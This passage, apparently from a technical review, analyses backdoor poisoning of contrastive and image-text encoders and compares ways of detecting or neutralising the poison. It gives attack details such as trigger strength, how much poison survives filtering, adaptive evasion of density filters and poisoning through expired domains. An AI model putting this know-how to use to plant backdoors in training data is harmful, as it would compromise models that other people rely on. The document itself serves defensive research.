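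To measure the overlap, the team defined an entanglement ratio. They treated the poisoned samples as an extra class, $c^\star$, and built a reference set with equally many samples from every class, including this one. For each image $x$ in a separate set $\mathcal{D}^t$ of clean target-class images, they found the $k$ reference samples with the nearest embeddings, $\mathcal{N}_k(f(x))$. The ratio for a class $c$ is the average share of these neighbours that belong to it:

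$$\mathrm{ER}(f,c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}^t}\left[\frac{1}{k}\,\Big|\{x' \in \mathcal{N}_k(f(x)) : x' \text{ belongs to } c\}\Big|\right]$$

The ratios add up to 100%, so if the neighbours were random, each class would get about 9% on CIFAR-10, counting the poisoned samples as an eleventh class, and about 1% on CIFAR-100. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, the poisoned samples had a ratio of about 31%, close to that of the target class itself. A neighbour of a clean target-class image was therefore about as likely to be a poisoned sample as another clean image of that class. In supervised models, the ratio for the poisoned samples was no higher than for an ordinary unrelated class.

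The exact figure for CIFAR-100 may be unreliable. The paper gives a sample size of 800 images per class, plus 1,000 clean target-class images for the test, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class. The team must have used other numbers for this dataset or counted several versions of the same image.

A more serious difficulty is that the poisoned samples are pictures of the target class, so an encoder that ignored the trigger would also place them among the clean pictures of that class and get a high ratio. The t-SNE plots in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) support this reading. After supervised training, poisoned samples clustered together, but after self-supervised training on the same images without labels, they lay close to images of their true class. The paper treats this as a sign that self-supervised learning can prevent backdoors. *Training set cleansing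 of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) similarly argues that a faint trigger hardly changes the picture, so without a false label the triggered copy should stay near the original.

When the attacker poisons only the target class, the poisoned images' true class is the target class, so a plot that shows them close to their true class also shows them entangled with the target class. A test of the backdoor must therefore use triggered images from other classes. In the earlier paper on CTRL, Li and colleagues used a different entanglement ratio that includes such images. They added the trigger to 1,000 clean images from all classes of CIFAR-10 and measured what share of each image's 100 nearest clean neighbours belonged to the target class. At the best trigger strength, the share reached 100%.

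The later ratio shows that poisoned samples are hard to separate from clean images in the training data, and the earlier one shows that the trigger can move an image of any class into the target class's region. Together they are good evidence of entanglement, at least on CIFAR-10.

Overlap can also occur in supervised learning, but the attacker has to design for it. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that a wide range of supervised attacks leave a separate cluster, then presents adaptive attacks designed to suppress it. In Li and colleagues' contrastive tests, overlap appeared without any special effort.

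### How the backdoor develops through the layers

An encoder processes an image in stages, from simple patterns such as edges to more complex features. Li and colleagues cut off a backdoored SimCLR encoder at several depths, fitted a classifier to the output of each shortened version, and measured each classifier's performance on CIFAR-10.

| Last part of the encoder kept | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
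|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Stage 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Stage 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Stage 4, block 2 (the full encoder) | 83.1% | 86.4% |

Both figures rise with depth, and the team concludes that the encoder extracts trigger features and class features together. If so, a defender would struggle to find a layer that processes only the trigger.

At the first cut, though, clean accuracy is already more than three-quarters of its final value, while the attack succeeds only slightly more often than the 10% expected by chance. Much of the class information is therefore available before the trigger has much effect, which suggests that the link between the trigger and the target class forms mainly in the later stages. The table includes no supervised model, and a supervised backdoor might develop in the same way, so the experiment does not show that contrastive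 backdoors differ from supervised ones.

The team also measured the later entanglement ratio at different depths and found patterns similar to those in the full encoder. If the patterns are also similar in the early stages, where the attack barely works, the ratio there probably reflects that poisoned samples are pictures of the target class.

### Why a stronger trigger can spoil the attack

In supervised learning, the label links the trigger to the target class. Li and colleagues argue that a contrastive attack needs two links instead. If the target class is dogs, every poisoned sample shows a dog with a trigger. The model learns to place these samples near clean pictures of dogs in its embedding space because they share dog features, and near one another because they share the trigger. When someone later adds the trigger to a picture of a panda, the model places it near the poisoned samples,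 and so near the dogs.

If this account is right, a contrastive attack needs a trigger of moderate strength. A very weak trigger will not move the panda, while a very strong one will dominate the poisoned samples during training, so that they drift away from the clean dogs and the panda follows them to the wrong place. A supervised attack has no such upper limit, because the label links the trigger to the target class however strong the trigger is.

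The measurements fit the prediction. As Li and colleagues strengthened the functional trigger, the supervised attack's success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there, with little effect on clean accuracy. The success rates of the contrastive attacks peaked and then collapsed, and the entanglement ratio rose and fell in a similar way. Patch triggers produced the same pattern. The table shows attack success rates for square patches of different widths, in pixels, on images 32 pixels wide.

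| Patch width | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Individual values are noisy. The paper elsewhere reports 33.2% for SimCLR with a five-pixel patch, compared with 57.0% in this table, but the collapse is much larger than that difference. Hiding the object is also unlikely to explain the collapse, since a ten-pixel patch covers only about a tenth of the image and already reduces SimCLR's rate to 0.1%. That rate is far below chance, so the encoder still responds to the patch, but it moves triggered images away from the target class.

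Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the original picture survives in the embedding of its triggered version. They used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $X$ be the embedding of a clean image and $X'$ the embedding of the same image with the trigger. Their estimate is

$$I(X;X') = \psi(k) - \frac{1}{k} - \big\langle \psi(n_X) + \psi(n_{X'}) \big\rangle + \psi(N)$$

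The estimator takes $N = 2{,}000$ images and treats each image's clean and triggered embeddings together as a single point. For each point, it finds the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour ($k = 5$), then counts how many images lie within the corresponding distance by their clean embeddings alone ($n_X$) and by their triggered embeddings alone ($n_{X'}$). Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm, and the angle brackets mean an average over the images. If images that are neighbours without the trigger remain neighbours with it, the counts stay small and the estimate is high.

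In the supervised model, mutual information dropped quickly to its minimum as the trigger got stronger, while the attack kept working. By then the attack depended only on the trigger. In the contrastive encoders, mutual information declined gradually, and the attack worked best while some of the picture's content remained. These estimates are rough because they come from 2,000 points in a high-dimensional space, so the trends are more reliable than the values.

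The CTRL paper had already offered a theoretical argument for the peak. Let $\alpha$ again be the trigger's share of a triggered image's embedding, $\tilde{x}_\star$ a triggered image from another class, and $x$ a clean image of the target class. If views of the same image nearly coincide and embeddings spread evenly over the space, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_\star)^\top f(x)\right] \geq \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

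where $\epsilon$ is a small non-negative number. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.1$, peaks at 0.55 near $\alpha = 0.78$, and falls to −0.05 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Li and colleagues take this to show that entanglement itself rises and then falls. It doesn't show that, because the right-hand side is only a lower bound, and the actual similarity could stay high while the bound falls. Their measurements are better evidence. In the same paper, the share of target-class neighbours rose from zero to 100% and dropped back to zero as the trigger got stronger, and the attack success rate followed a little later.

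Feature suppression offers a reason for the collapse. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen (2020) built datasets in which the two views of a picture shared several competing features, and found that a few easy features could suppress or entirely prevent learning of the others. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) adds that minimising the InfoNCE loss does not in general prevent this. A strong trigger that appears in both views is an easy feature. In the SimCLR calculation above, an encoder that already matched poisoned views by their trigger could gain only another 0.05 by also using the dog. Supervised models suppress features too, but the attack still works because the label connects the trigger to the target class.

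The limit on trigger strength applies to the training data. CTRL reached its headline attack success rate of 99% with a test-time trigger five times as strong as the one in the poisoned samples. When the two were equally strong, the rate was 36%. A defender therefore cannot count on an overly strong trigger to make the attack fail.

### How far the findings carry

In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) re-ran six poisoning attacks on contrastive encoders, also with ResNet-18 and 1% poison. On CIFAR-10, CTRL succeeded 97.9% of the time with SimCLR and about 66% with BYOL, close to Li and colleagues' figures. With MoCo v2 it succeeded about 10% of the time, which is chance, whereas Li and colleagues reported 89.1% with MoCo. Dai and colleagues suggest that MoCo v2's slowly updated second encoder makes it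 less sensitive to the trigger, but the original MoCo has one too. The discrepancy matters because the 31% entanglement ratio also comes from MoCo.

The re-test also supports the idea that the trigger draws images together. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CTRL's trigger raised the average cosine similarity between images from different classes by 0.31. With MoCo v2, where the attack failed, the increase was less than 0.01.

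On ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate stayed near chance with all four methods that Dai and colleagues tried. They used images 224 pixels wide and suggest that a fixed change to the frequencies is spread too thinly at that size. The CTRL experiments had used ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64 pixels. Two newer attacks, Noisy Alignment and BLTO, did work on the larger images. Noisy Alignment succeeded nearly every time with three of the methods and about 85% of the time with MoCo v2. BLTO tunes its trigger by simulating contrastive training. Li and colleagues did not measure either attack. In Noisy Alignment, a crop may contain the trigger but no target-class features, so the poisoned samples may not overlap with the target class in the same way.

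Li and colleagues' explanation does not apply directly to image-text models, which they did not study. It depends on poisoned images that show the target class, but an attacker who writes the captions does not need such images. The attacker's captions work much like false labels, so poisoned samples in CLIP's training data may be easier to tell apart from clean ones than poisoned samples in image-only data.

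## Finding poisoned samples in the training data

Whoever holds the training data can try to remove the poisoned samples. The usual procedure is to train a model on the suspect data, use it to score every sample, discard the most suspicious ones and train again from scratch. Two measures of how well this works are the detection rate, which is the share of poisoned samples that the filter catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean samples that it discards. Most of the signs used to tell poisoned samples from clean ones come from research on supervised models.

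### Low loss

Anti-Backdoor Learning is a supervised defence that relies on models learning poisoned samples early in training. It isolates the samples whose loss drops fastest, then trains the model to raise its loss on them so that it unlearns the trigger. Li and colleagues tested the isolation step on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. Because the contrastive loss has a different scale from the supervised loss, they set the cut-off for isolating samples at a fixed fraction of the largest drop in loss. The table shows detection rates for a patch trigger and for the functional trigger, which alters an image's frequencies.

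| Share of data isolated | Functional, contrastive | Functional, supervised | Patch, contrastive | Patch, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 93.6% |
| 5% | 39.6% | 99.4% | 24.3% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 43.6% | 99.8% |

Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 500 carry the trigger. Isolating 500 images catches 464 of the poisoned ones in supervised learning and 12 in contrastive learning. Picking 500 at random would catch five.

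The filter catches much more of the contrastive poison as it isolates more data. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the low poisoning rate, but a random 5% of the data would contain only 5% of the poison, not 39.6%. Low loss is therefore a weak sign of contrastive poison. The poisoned images seem to have losses slightly above the very lowest, which probably belong to clean images that are unusually easy to match. The filter is still little use to a defender, because isolating a fifth of the data misses 182 of the 500 poisoned images.

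Loss is also a poor way to detect poisoned samples in image-text data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned sample is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Across ten attacks on a ResNet-50 encoder, treating low loss as suspicious gave an AUC between 28% and 64%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss is noisy because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. But noise alone would pull the AUC towards 50%, so it doesn't explain the 28% for a patch trigger, which means that poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones. A false caption may be hard to fit until the model has learned the trigger, which appeared in only one pair in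 ten thousand.

### A separate cluster

Activation clustering sorts the training images by class, splits each class's embeddings into two clusters, and uses a silhouette score to measure how cleanly they separate. It takes the class with the cleanest split as the target class and the smaller of that class's two clusters as the poison. Even when Li and colleagues supplied the class labels, the target class split less cleanly than some clean classes, so the method would have identified the wrong class. This would make sense if poisoned and clean images of the target class are entangled.

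SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyser, treats each embedding as the sum of a class identity and a variation around it. It looks for the class whose embeddings fit a mixture of two groups better than a single group. Li and colleagues fitted this model to 1,000 test images and applied it to 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean ones, using SimCLR for the contrastive encoder.

| False positive rate | Functional, contrastive | Functional, supervised | Patch, contrastive | Patch, supervised |
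|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28.0% | 63.0% | 28.4% | 51.5% |
| 1% | 28.0% | 66.5% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| 2% | 28.0% | 68.0% | 76.7% | 85.5% |

With the functional trigger, SCAn detects far fewer poisoned samples under contrastive learning than under supervised learning, and allowing four times as many false positives does not help. With the patch trigger, the gap is less than nine points at a 1% false positive rate. Contrastive training therefore hides some triggers better than others. The difference may arise because the patch attack on SimCLR was much weaker than the functional one. Poisoned samples may be easier to separate when their trigger is only weakly linked to the target class, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

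Detection was also easier for SCAn in this test than it would be in practice. Half of the test images, 5,000 in all, were poisoned. In a training set of 50,000 images with 1% poison, a curator would have to find 500.

### Low confidence

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* first trains an encoder without labels. It then fits a classifier on all the labelled images and discards those whose labels get a low probability. This works when the attacker uses false labels. If an image of a truck with the trigger is labelled "dog", the encoder still places it near other trucks, so the classifier gives "dog" a low probability.

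When a contrastive attack poisons only images of the target class, such as dogs, every triggered image still shows a dog. Li and colleagues found that the classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones from the target class, and its confidence varied less, so no threshold would separate the two groups. A more basic problem is that the defence begins by training an encoder without labels on the poisoned data, which is the step in which a contrastive backdoor forms.

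### Dense and sparse neighbourhoods

Li and colleagues had more success with density. They measured the average distance between embeddings in each class of CIFAR-10, treating the triggered inputs as an extra class. After rescaling, this distance was 0.0 for the triggered inputs and at least 0.56 for every clean class. The zero presumably marks the smallest value in the comparison, not identical embeddings.

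At first sight this contradicts the finding that poisoned samples overlap with the target class. A toy calculation, which comes from none of the papers, shows how both can be true. Suppose the clean dog pictures lie at distance $r$ from a common centre, in unrelated directions, and the poisoned ones lie at a smaller distance $s$ from the same centre. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so Pythagoras gives the typical distances:

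$$d_{\text{clean, clean}} = \sqrt{2}\,r, \qquad d_{\text{clean, poisoned}} = \sqrt{r^2+s^2}, \qquad d_{\text{poisoned, poisoned}} = \sqrt{2}\,s$$

With $r = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, two clean dog images are 1.41 apart, a clean one and a poisoned one are 1.02 apart, and two poisoned ones are 0.28 apart. A clean dog image's nearest neighbours are therefore mostly poisoned, so a measure of overlap such as the entanglement ratio is high. A poisoned image's nearest neighbours are also poisoned, and much closer. Activation clustering fails because it relies on the two groups being side by side, and these share a centre. A method that detects dense regions can succeed.

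Li and colleagues used DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that counts a point as part of a dense region if at least $N_{\min}$ points lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3, where the graph of neighbour distances bends most sharply, and discarded the densest clusters. On a SimCLR encoder with 1% poison, $N_{\min} = 30$ caught 96.6% of the poison with a 10.2% false positive rate, and $N_{\min} = 100$ caught 80.1% with a 0.4% false positive rate. OPTICS, a related algorithm that depends less on its settings, caught 99.6% with no false positives. But on a dataset of only 50,000 tiny images, it took an hour and a half, while DBSCAN took about ten seconds.

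Huang and colleagues also use density to find poison in CLIP's training data, but they discard the samples with the emptiest surroundings. Their simplest score is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, written $k\text{-dist}$. A refinement called SLOF compares that distance with the same distance for each of the image's neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(x)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(x)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

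Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, and a high score marks $x$ as an outlier. For example, with $k = 16$, if the sixteenth-nearest neighbour of an image is at distance 0.8, and each of its 16 nearest neighbours has its own sixteenth-nearest neighbour at distance 0.4, the score is 2.

The two papers therefore use the score in opposite directions, but they largely agree about the geometry. Huang and colleagues also describe CLIP's poisoned samples as "tightly clustered" and far from the clean data. They find sparse neighbourhoods around poisoned images because they compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs instead of the whole dataset. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, such a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average. It seldom includes another poisoned image, so a poisoned image's sixteenth-nearest neighbour is a distant clean sample. Li and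 colleagues search the whole dataset, which contains all 500 poisoned images.

Whether a filter works also depends on the cluster's position. In the toy example, a poisoned image with no other poison in its batch is 1.02 from the clean dogs, which are 1.41 from one another. It would look less isolated than a clean dog, so a filter that discards isolated samples should fail on image-only poison of this kind. *DEFUSE*, by Chen and colleagues, reports such a failure. When Huang's filter discarded 10% of the data, it caught 93.8% of the poison from a basic CLIP backdoor but 8.5% from SSL-Backdoor, slightly less than the 10% expected by chance.

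Batch size doesn't fully explain the CLIP results. Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 5%, so a random batch of 2,048 pairs contained about 100 poisoned ones. The sixteen nearest neighbours of a poisoned image should then also be poisoned and close to it. Yet $k\text{-dist}$ still had an AUC of 100%, so the poisoned images apparently remained further from one another than clean images were from their nearest neighbours. At 10% poison, the AUC of SLOF fell to 63%, but raising $k$ from 16 to 256 brought it back to 99.99%.

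Other scores did change direction. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, had an AUC of 99% at 0.01% poison and 0.3% at 1% poison. A defender who did not know the poisoning rate would therefore not know which end of the ranking to discard. Cognitive Distillation, a supervised defence, finds the smallest part of an image that reproduces the model's output. In supervised models, that part is unusually small for poisoned images, but Huang and colleagues found it unusually large in CLIP and reversed the score. For the patch, the reversed score had an AUC of 97% on a ResNet-50 but 8% on a vision transformer, a different type of image encoder.

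### How well the density filter works on captioned data

On the ResNet-50, SLOF had an AUC above 98% for nine of the ten attacks. The exception was a clean-label attack, which puts the trigger only on images whose captions already name the target. Catching 95% of the poisoned pairs meant discarding 11% of the clean pairs for this attack, but wrongly flagging only 0.25% of them for the patch trigger. The clean-label attack's poisoned images may stand out less because they often show the target class, much as in image-only attacks.

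The vision transformer gave worse results. Catching 95% of the poisoned samples meant also flagging 23% of the clean samples for the patch attack and 79% for the clean-label attack, though that attack succeeded only 19% of the time on this encoder. Huang and colleagues point out that the defender can clean the data with a ResNet-50 and then train any encoder on what remains. Scoring the dataset takes about 15 minutes on four large GPUs, but the defender first has to train a model, which takes far longer.

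Huang and colleagues also considered an adaptive attacker who controls training and adds a penalty on the SLOF score of poisoned samples. Detection improved slightly, from an AUC of 99.86% to 100%. They argue that to evade detection, the attacker would have to make the poison look ordinary in every possible random batch, not just in those seen during training. That is plausible, but they report only one such attack, with one trigger. An attacker who can only poison data couldn't add the penalty, and might do better to choose pictures and captions that match.

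When Huang and colleagues ran the filter on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison, it found placeholder pictures with the text "this image is no longer available", whose captions described the missing photo, and 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. They suspected that the cake pictures had created a backdoor by accident. They searched for a pattern that would pull other images towards the cake caption and found one that worked 92% of the time on their own model and 99% on a public model from the OpenCLIP project.

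Running the same search for "great white shark" as a check produced patterns that worked 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from a cake picture and the shark searches started from random values. Still, a caption that occurs 798 times with nearly the same picture closely resembles what an attacker would insert.

### Searching for the trigger itself

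Some filters look for the trigger in the image instead of an unusual position in the embedding space. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues introduced one called PatchSearch in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023). It finds and removes images that contain a patch trigger. They report that it outperforms the defence of Saha and colleagues, even though that defence needs a trusted set of clean data and PatchSearch does not.

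PatchSearch depends heavily on a classifier trained after the search to recognise the poison. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the search alone caught 23.1% of SSL-Backdoor's poisoned samples, and adding the classifier raised this to 98.3%. The attack success rate after retraining was 0.9%. However, they used 10,000 clean images for the classifier step, which weakens the advantage of not needing trusted data. Against a CLIP backdoor, PatchSearch caught only 26.9% of the poison even with the classifier. It is also of little use against triggers such as CTRL's, which leave no patch to find.

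PoisonCAM, from *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023), also targets patches. It hides parts of an image to find the region that determines which cluster the image falls into. ASSET, also from 2023, makes no assumption about patches and fine-tunes the backdoored model into a detector. According to Chen and colleagues, ASSET needs clean data from the same distribution as the training set. For a scraped dataset, somebody would have to vet those images first.

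### Captions that do not fit

In image-text data, another sign of poisoning is a caption that doesn't match its image, such as a "cat" caption on a triggered picture of a deer. Earlier filters discarded pairs whose image and caption embeddings had low similarity, but many clean web images also have poorly matching captions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, show that the similarity scores of poisoned and clean pairs overlap substantially. They propose CASCADE, which uses the mismatch only to pick out the clearest cases and then uses captions to classify the rest.

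Let $v$ be the embedding of an image and $t$ the embedding of its caption. A network taken from an image-captioning model predicts from $v$ what the caption's embedding should be, $\hat t$. The mismatch is

$$\Delta = \left|\cos(v,\hat t) - \cos(v,t)\right|$$

CASCADE sets aside the pairs with clearly small mismatches as clean and takes the $q$ pairs with the largest mismatches as a reference set of presumed poison. For every remaining caption it computes $\alpha$, which is 1 minus the caption's average cosine similarity to the reference captions. The $i$-th reference caption gets a score $\alpha_i$ in the same way, by comparison with the other references. The filter then calculates

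$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \geq \alpha\}}{q+1}$$

and accepts the pair as clean if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\epsilon$. With 99 references and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it accepts a caption only if at most four references are as far from the others as this caption is from them.

The technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that at most a share $\epsilon$ of the poisoned pairs will pass as clean. This holds only if the poisoned pairs under test are exchangeable with the reference set, meaning that swapping pairs between the two groups would not change their joint distribution. But CASCADE uses the pairs with the most extreme mismatch as references and tests the less extreme ones. The condition may hold roughly if all the poisoned captions come from the same few templates, since the captions in both groups would then be worded similarly. Clean pairs with bad captions can also end up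 in the reference set.

In CASCADE's threat model, the attacker inserts the name of the target class into caption templates. Carlini and Terzis instead took varied captions from the training set, which would form a looser group. In a clean-label attack, the caption fits the picture, so there may be little mismatch to detect.

Across nine attacks on Conceptual Captions with 0.5% poison, CASCADE's average false positive rate was 5.79% at the threshold that catches every poisoned pair. At that rate, a defender filtering 3 million pairs would discard about 170,000 clean ones. Finding that threshold requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, so a defender would have to choose a threshold without knowing whether it catches them all.

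### The poison that remains

A high detection rate can still leave enough poisoned images for the attack to work. Li and colleagues filtered CIFAR-10 with DBSCAN and then retrained encoders on the remaining images. The table converts their detection rates into numbers of images. It also estimates how much of the remaining target class is poisoned, assuming the filter removed no clean images from that class.

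| Poisoning rate | $N_{\min}$ | Poisoned images before | Poisoned images left | Share of target class | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 500 | 17 | 0.4% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 500 | about 100 | 2.2% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 2,500 | 30 | 1.2% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 2,500 | 55 | 2.2% | 59.8% |

With 17 poisoned images left, the attack works only slightly more often than the 10% expected by chance. With about 100 left, it works almost half the time, even though the filter removed four-fifths of the poison. But the attack worked more often with 55 images left than with 100. This may be because, at 5% poison, half of the target class is poisoned, so a good filter removes half of the class and the surviving poison makes up a larger share of what is left. Four training runs are too few to confirm this explanation.

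The stricter setting, $N_{\min} = 100$, discards hardly any clean data, so its false positive rate is lower, but it protects the encoder much less. At 1% poison, the looser setting discarded about 5,000 clean images, yet clean accuracy was less than two points lower than with the stricter setting.

False positives look worse on web data, where poison is much rarer. Suppose 300 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, about the number that Carlini and Terzis needed for a 50% success rate. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would discard 285 poisoned pairs and about 30,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in a hundred discarded pairs would be poisoned, so a curator could not sensibly treat each one as evidence of an attack.

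Losing 30,000 training pairs hardly matters. When Huang and colleagues discarded 10% of their data, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one percentage point, from about 17%. The attack success rate dropped below 1% for most triggers. It remained at 9.6% for a trigger that changes the photo's colours and at 15% for an attack with three triggers and several targets, although the filter ranked most of the poison from both attacks as highly suspicious.

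The 15 poisoned pairs that the filter misses are the greater concern. They are probably too few for a backdoor, but a targeted attack on a single image can work with three poisoned pairs. An attacker who expects the filter can also add more. If the detection rate stays at 95%, the filter would miss 300 of 6,000 poisoned pairs. It would miss 2,000 if the attacker poisoned all 40,000 LAION-400M images that they could control through expired domains.

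## Training on poisoned data without learning the backdoor

Filtering leaves some poison behind, so other defences keep the suspect data and change the training. They assume that the association planted by the attacker is weaker than a true one, or easier to break. In image-text data, the poison usually pairs an image containing the trigger with a caption about something else, and a defender can try to keep the model from learning to match the two. In image-only data, both halves of a pair come from the same image, so there is no such mismatch, and a defender has to disturb the trigger or use some other sign of poisoning, such as density.

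### Giving images different captions

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) proposes RoCLIP, a defence based on how the encoders learn early in training. Thousands of dog pictures with dog captions push the encoders in the same direction, so the similarity between these pictures and their captions rises quickly. A truck picture with the trigger and a dog caption gets no such reinforcement, and at first its embedding is not close to those of the dog captions. RoCLIP therefore gives images substitute captions for part of the training.

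RoCLIP keeps a pool $\mathcal{P}$ of caption embeddings, about 2% as many as there are training pairs, and refreshes it with every batch. Every third epoch, it pairs each image with the closest caption in the pool. If $v_i$ is the image's embedding, the substitute is

$$t_{\mathrm{nn}(i)} = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \lVert v_i - p \rVert$$

and the loss treats it as the true caption. A dog picture usually finds another caption about a dog. The triggered truck probably finds one about a truck, which weakens the link between the trigger and "dog". In the other epochs RoCLIP uses the original captions, because the substitutes are often wrong, especially at the start. Throughout training it also crops, flips, recolours and blurs the images, and swaps, deletes or replaces words in the captions.

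Yang and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. With 150 poisoned pairs, or 0.015% of the data, RoCLIP cut a patch trigger's attack success rate from 78% to 0%. It cut the number of successful targeted attacks from 15 to two out of 16. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third, though they describe RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy as similar to CLIP's. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 22.2% to 24.1%.

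A smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs separates the effect of the pool from that of the augmentation.

| Training | Backdoor ASR | Targeted attacks that succeed | Linear-probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.3% | 75% | 62.1% |
| Pool only | 0.67% | 0% | 60.1% |
| Augmentation only | 0.33% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Against this backdoor, augmentation alone worked about as well as RoCLIP and produced a better encoder, probably because random crops often cut off a patch in the corner and colour changes alter it. RoCLIP's pool did help against targeted attacks, which have no trigger for augmentation to damage.

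### Deciding which pairs to trust

The false association is weak only briefly. Yang and colleagues measured how much clean data a defender would lose by discarding the worst-matched image-caption pairs after one epoch of ordinary training. Catching 75% of the poisoned pairs meant discarding 16% of the clean pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, and 98% at a rate of 0.1%. At the higher rate, a quarter of the poisoned pairs already matched better than almost all the clean ones, which is the opposite of the pattern RoCLIP relies on.

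*Better Safe than Sorry*, from the same group, introduces SafeCLIP, which tries to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones before the model links the trigger to the target caption. For five epochs, it trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. The triggered truck image should end up near other truck images, and its caption near captions about dogs. During this stage, SafeCLIP also replaces one of the two views in each positive pair with its nearest neighbour from a random pool, which makes triggered images less likely to cluster by their trigger.

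SafeCLIP then makes one pass through all the pairs with CLIP's loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This brings large groups of matching images and captions together but should leave the poisoned pairs apart. Next, it calculates the cosine similarity $s_i$ of each pair and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the results. The probability that a pair belongs to the curve with the higher mean is

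$$p_i = \frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + \pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the weights $\pi$ give each curve's share of the pairs, and $\mu_1 > \mu_2$. Pairs with $p_i > 0.9$ form the safe set, and the rest form the risky set. From then on, SafeCLIP applies CLIP's loss only to the safe set, with augmentation, and trains on the risky images and captions separately. After each epoch it scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point of the data.

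The defense is sensitive to the number of slow passes. In tests with targeted attacks, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set with no slow pass, 0.09% with one, and 6.8% with two.

On Conceptual Captions, again with a ResNet-50, SafeCLIP cut a patch trigger's success rate from 100% to 0% when 0.05% of the training data was poisoned. It cut the success rate of a trigger image blended into the whole picture from 100% to 0.3% when 0.15% was poisoned. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 19.4% to 18.2% on ImageNet but rose by 0.9 points on average over ten datasets. RoCLIP lost 9.7 points on the same average. However, the team trained RoCLIP for half as many epochs and swapped captions every second epoch, and both choices probably lowered its accuracy.

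It is unclear which part of SafeCLIP stops backdoors, because the experiments that remove one component at a time all use targeted attacks. Augmentation may account for much of the protection, since SafeCLIP applies to its safe pairs the same kind of augmentation that almost eliminated the patch backdoor in RoCLIP's test.

An outside test partly supports that reading. Huang and colleagues measured how well SafeCLIP's sorting step separates poisoned from clean pairs on Conceptual Captions. With a ResNet-50, the AUC (50% for random guessing) was 83% for a patch, but 57% for a blended trigger, 46% for a colour filter and 47% for a clean-label attack. Yet *Better Safe than Sorry* reports success rates near zero for a blended trigger and a clean-label attack on the same dataset, so something other than the sorting may be stopping these attacks. The comparison is not exact, because Huang and colleagues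 took their poisoned captions from templates, while SafeCLIP's tests took them from the training set, and neither paper tests whether this difference affects the results.

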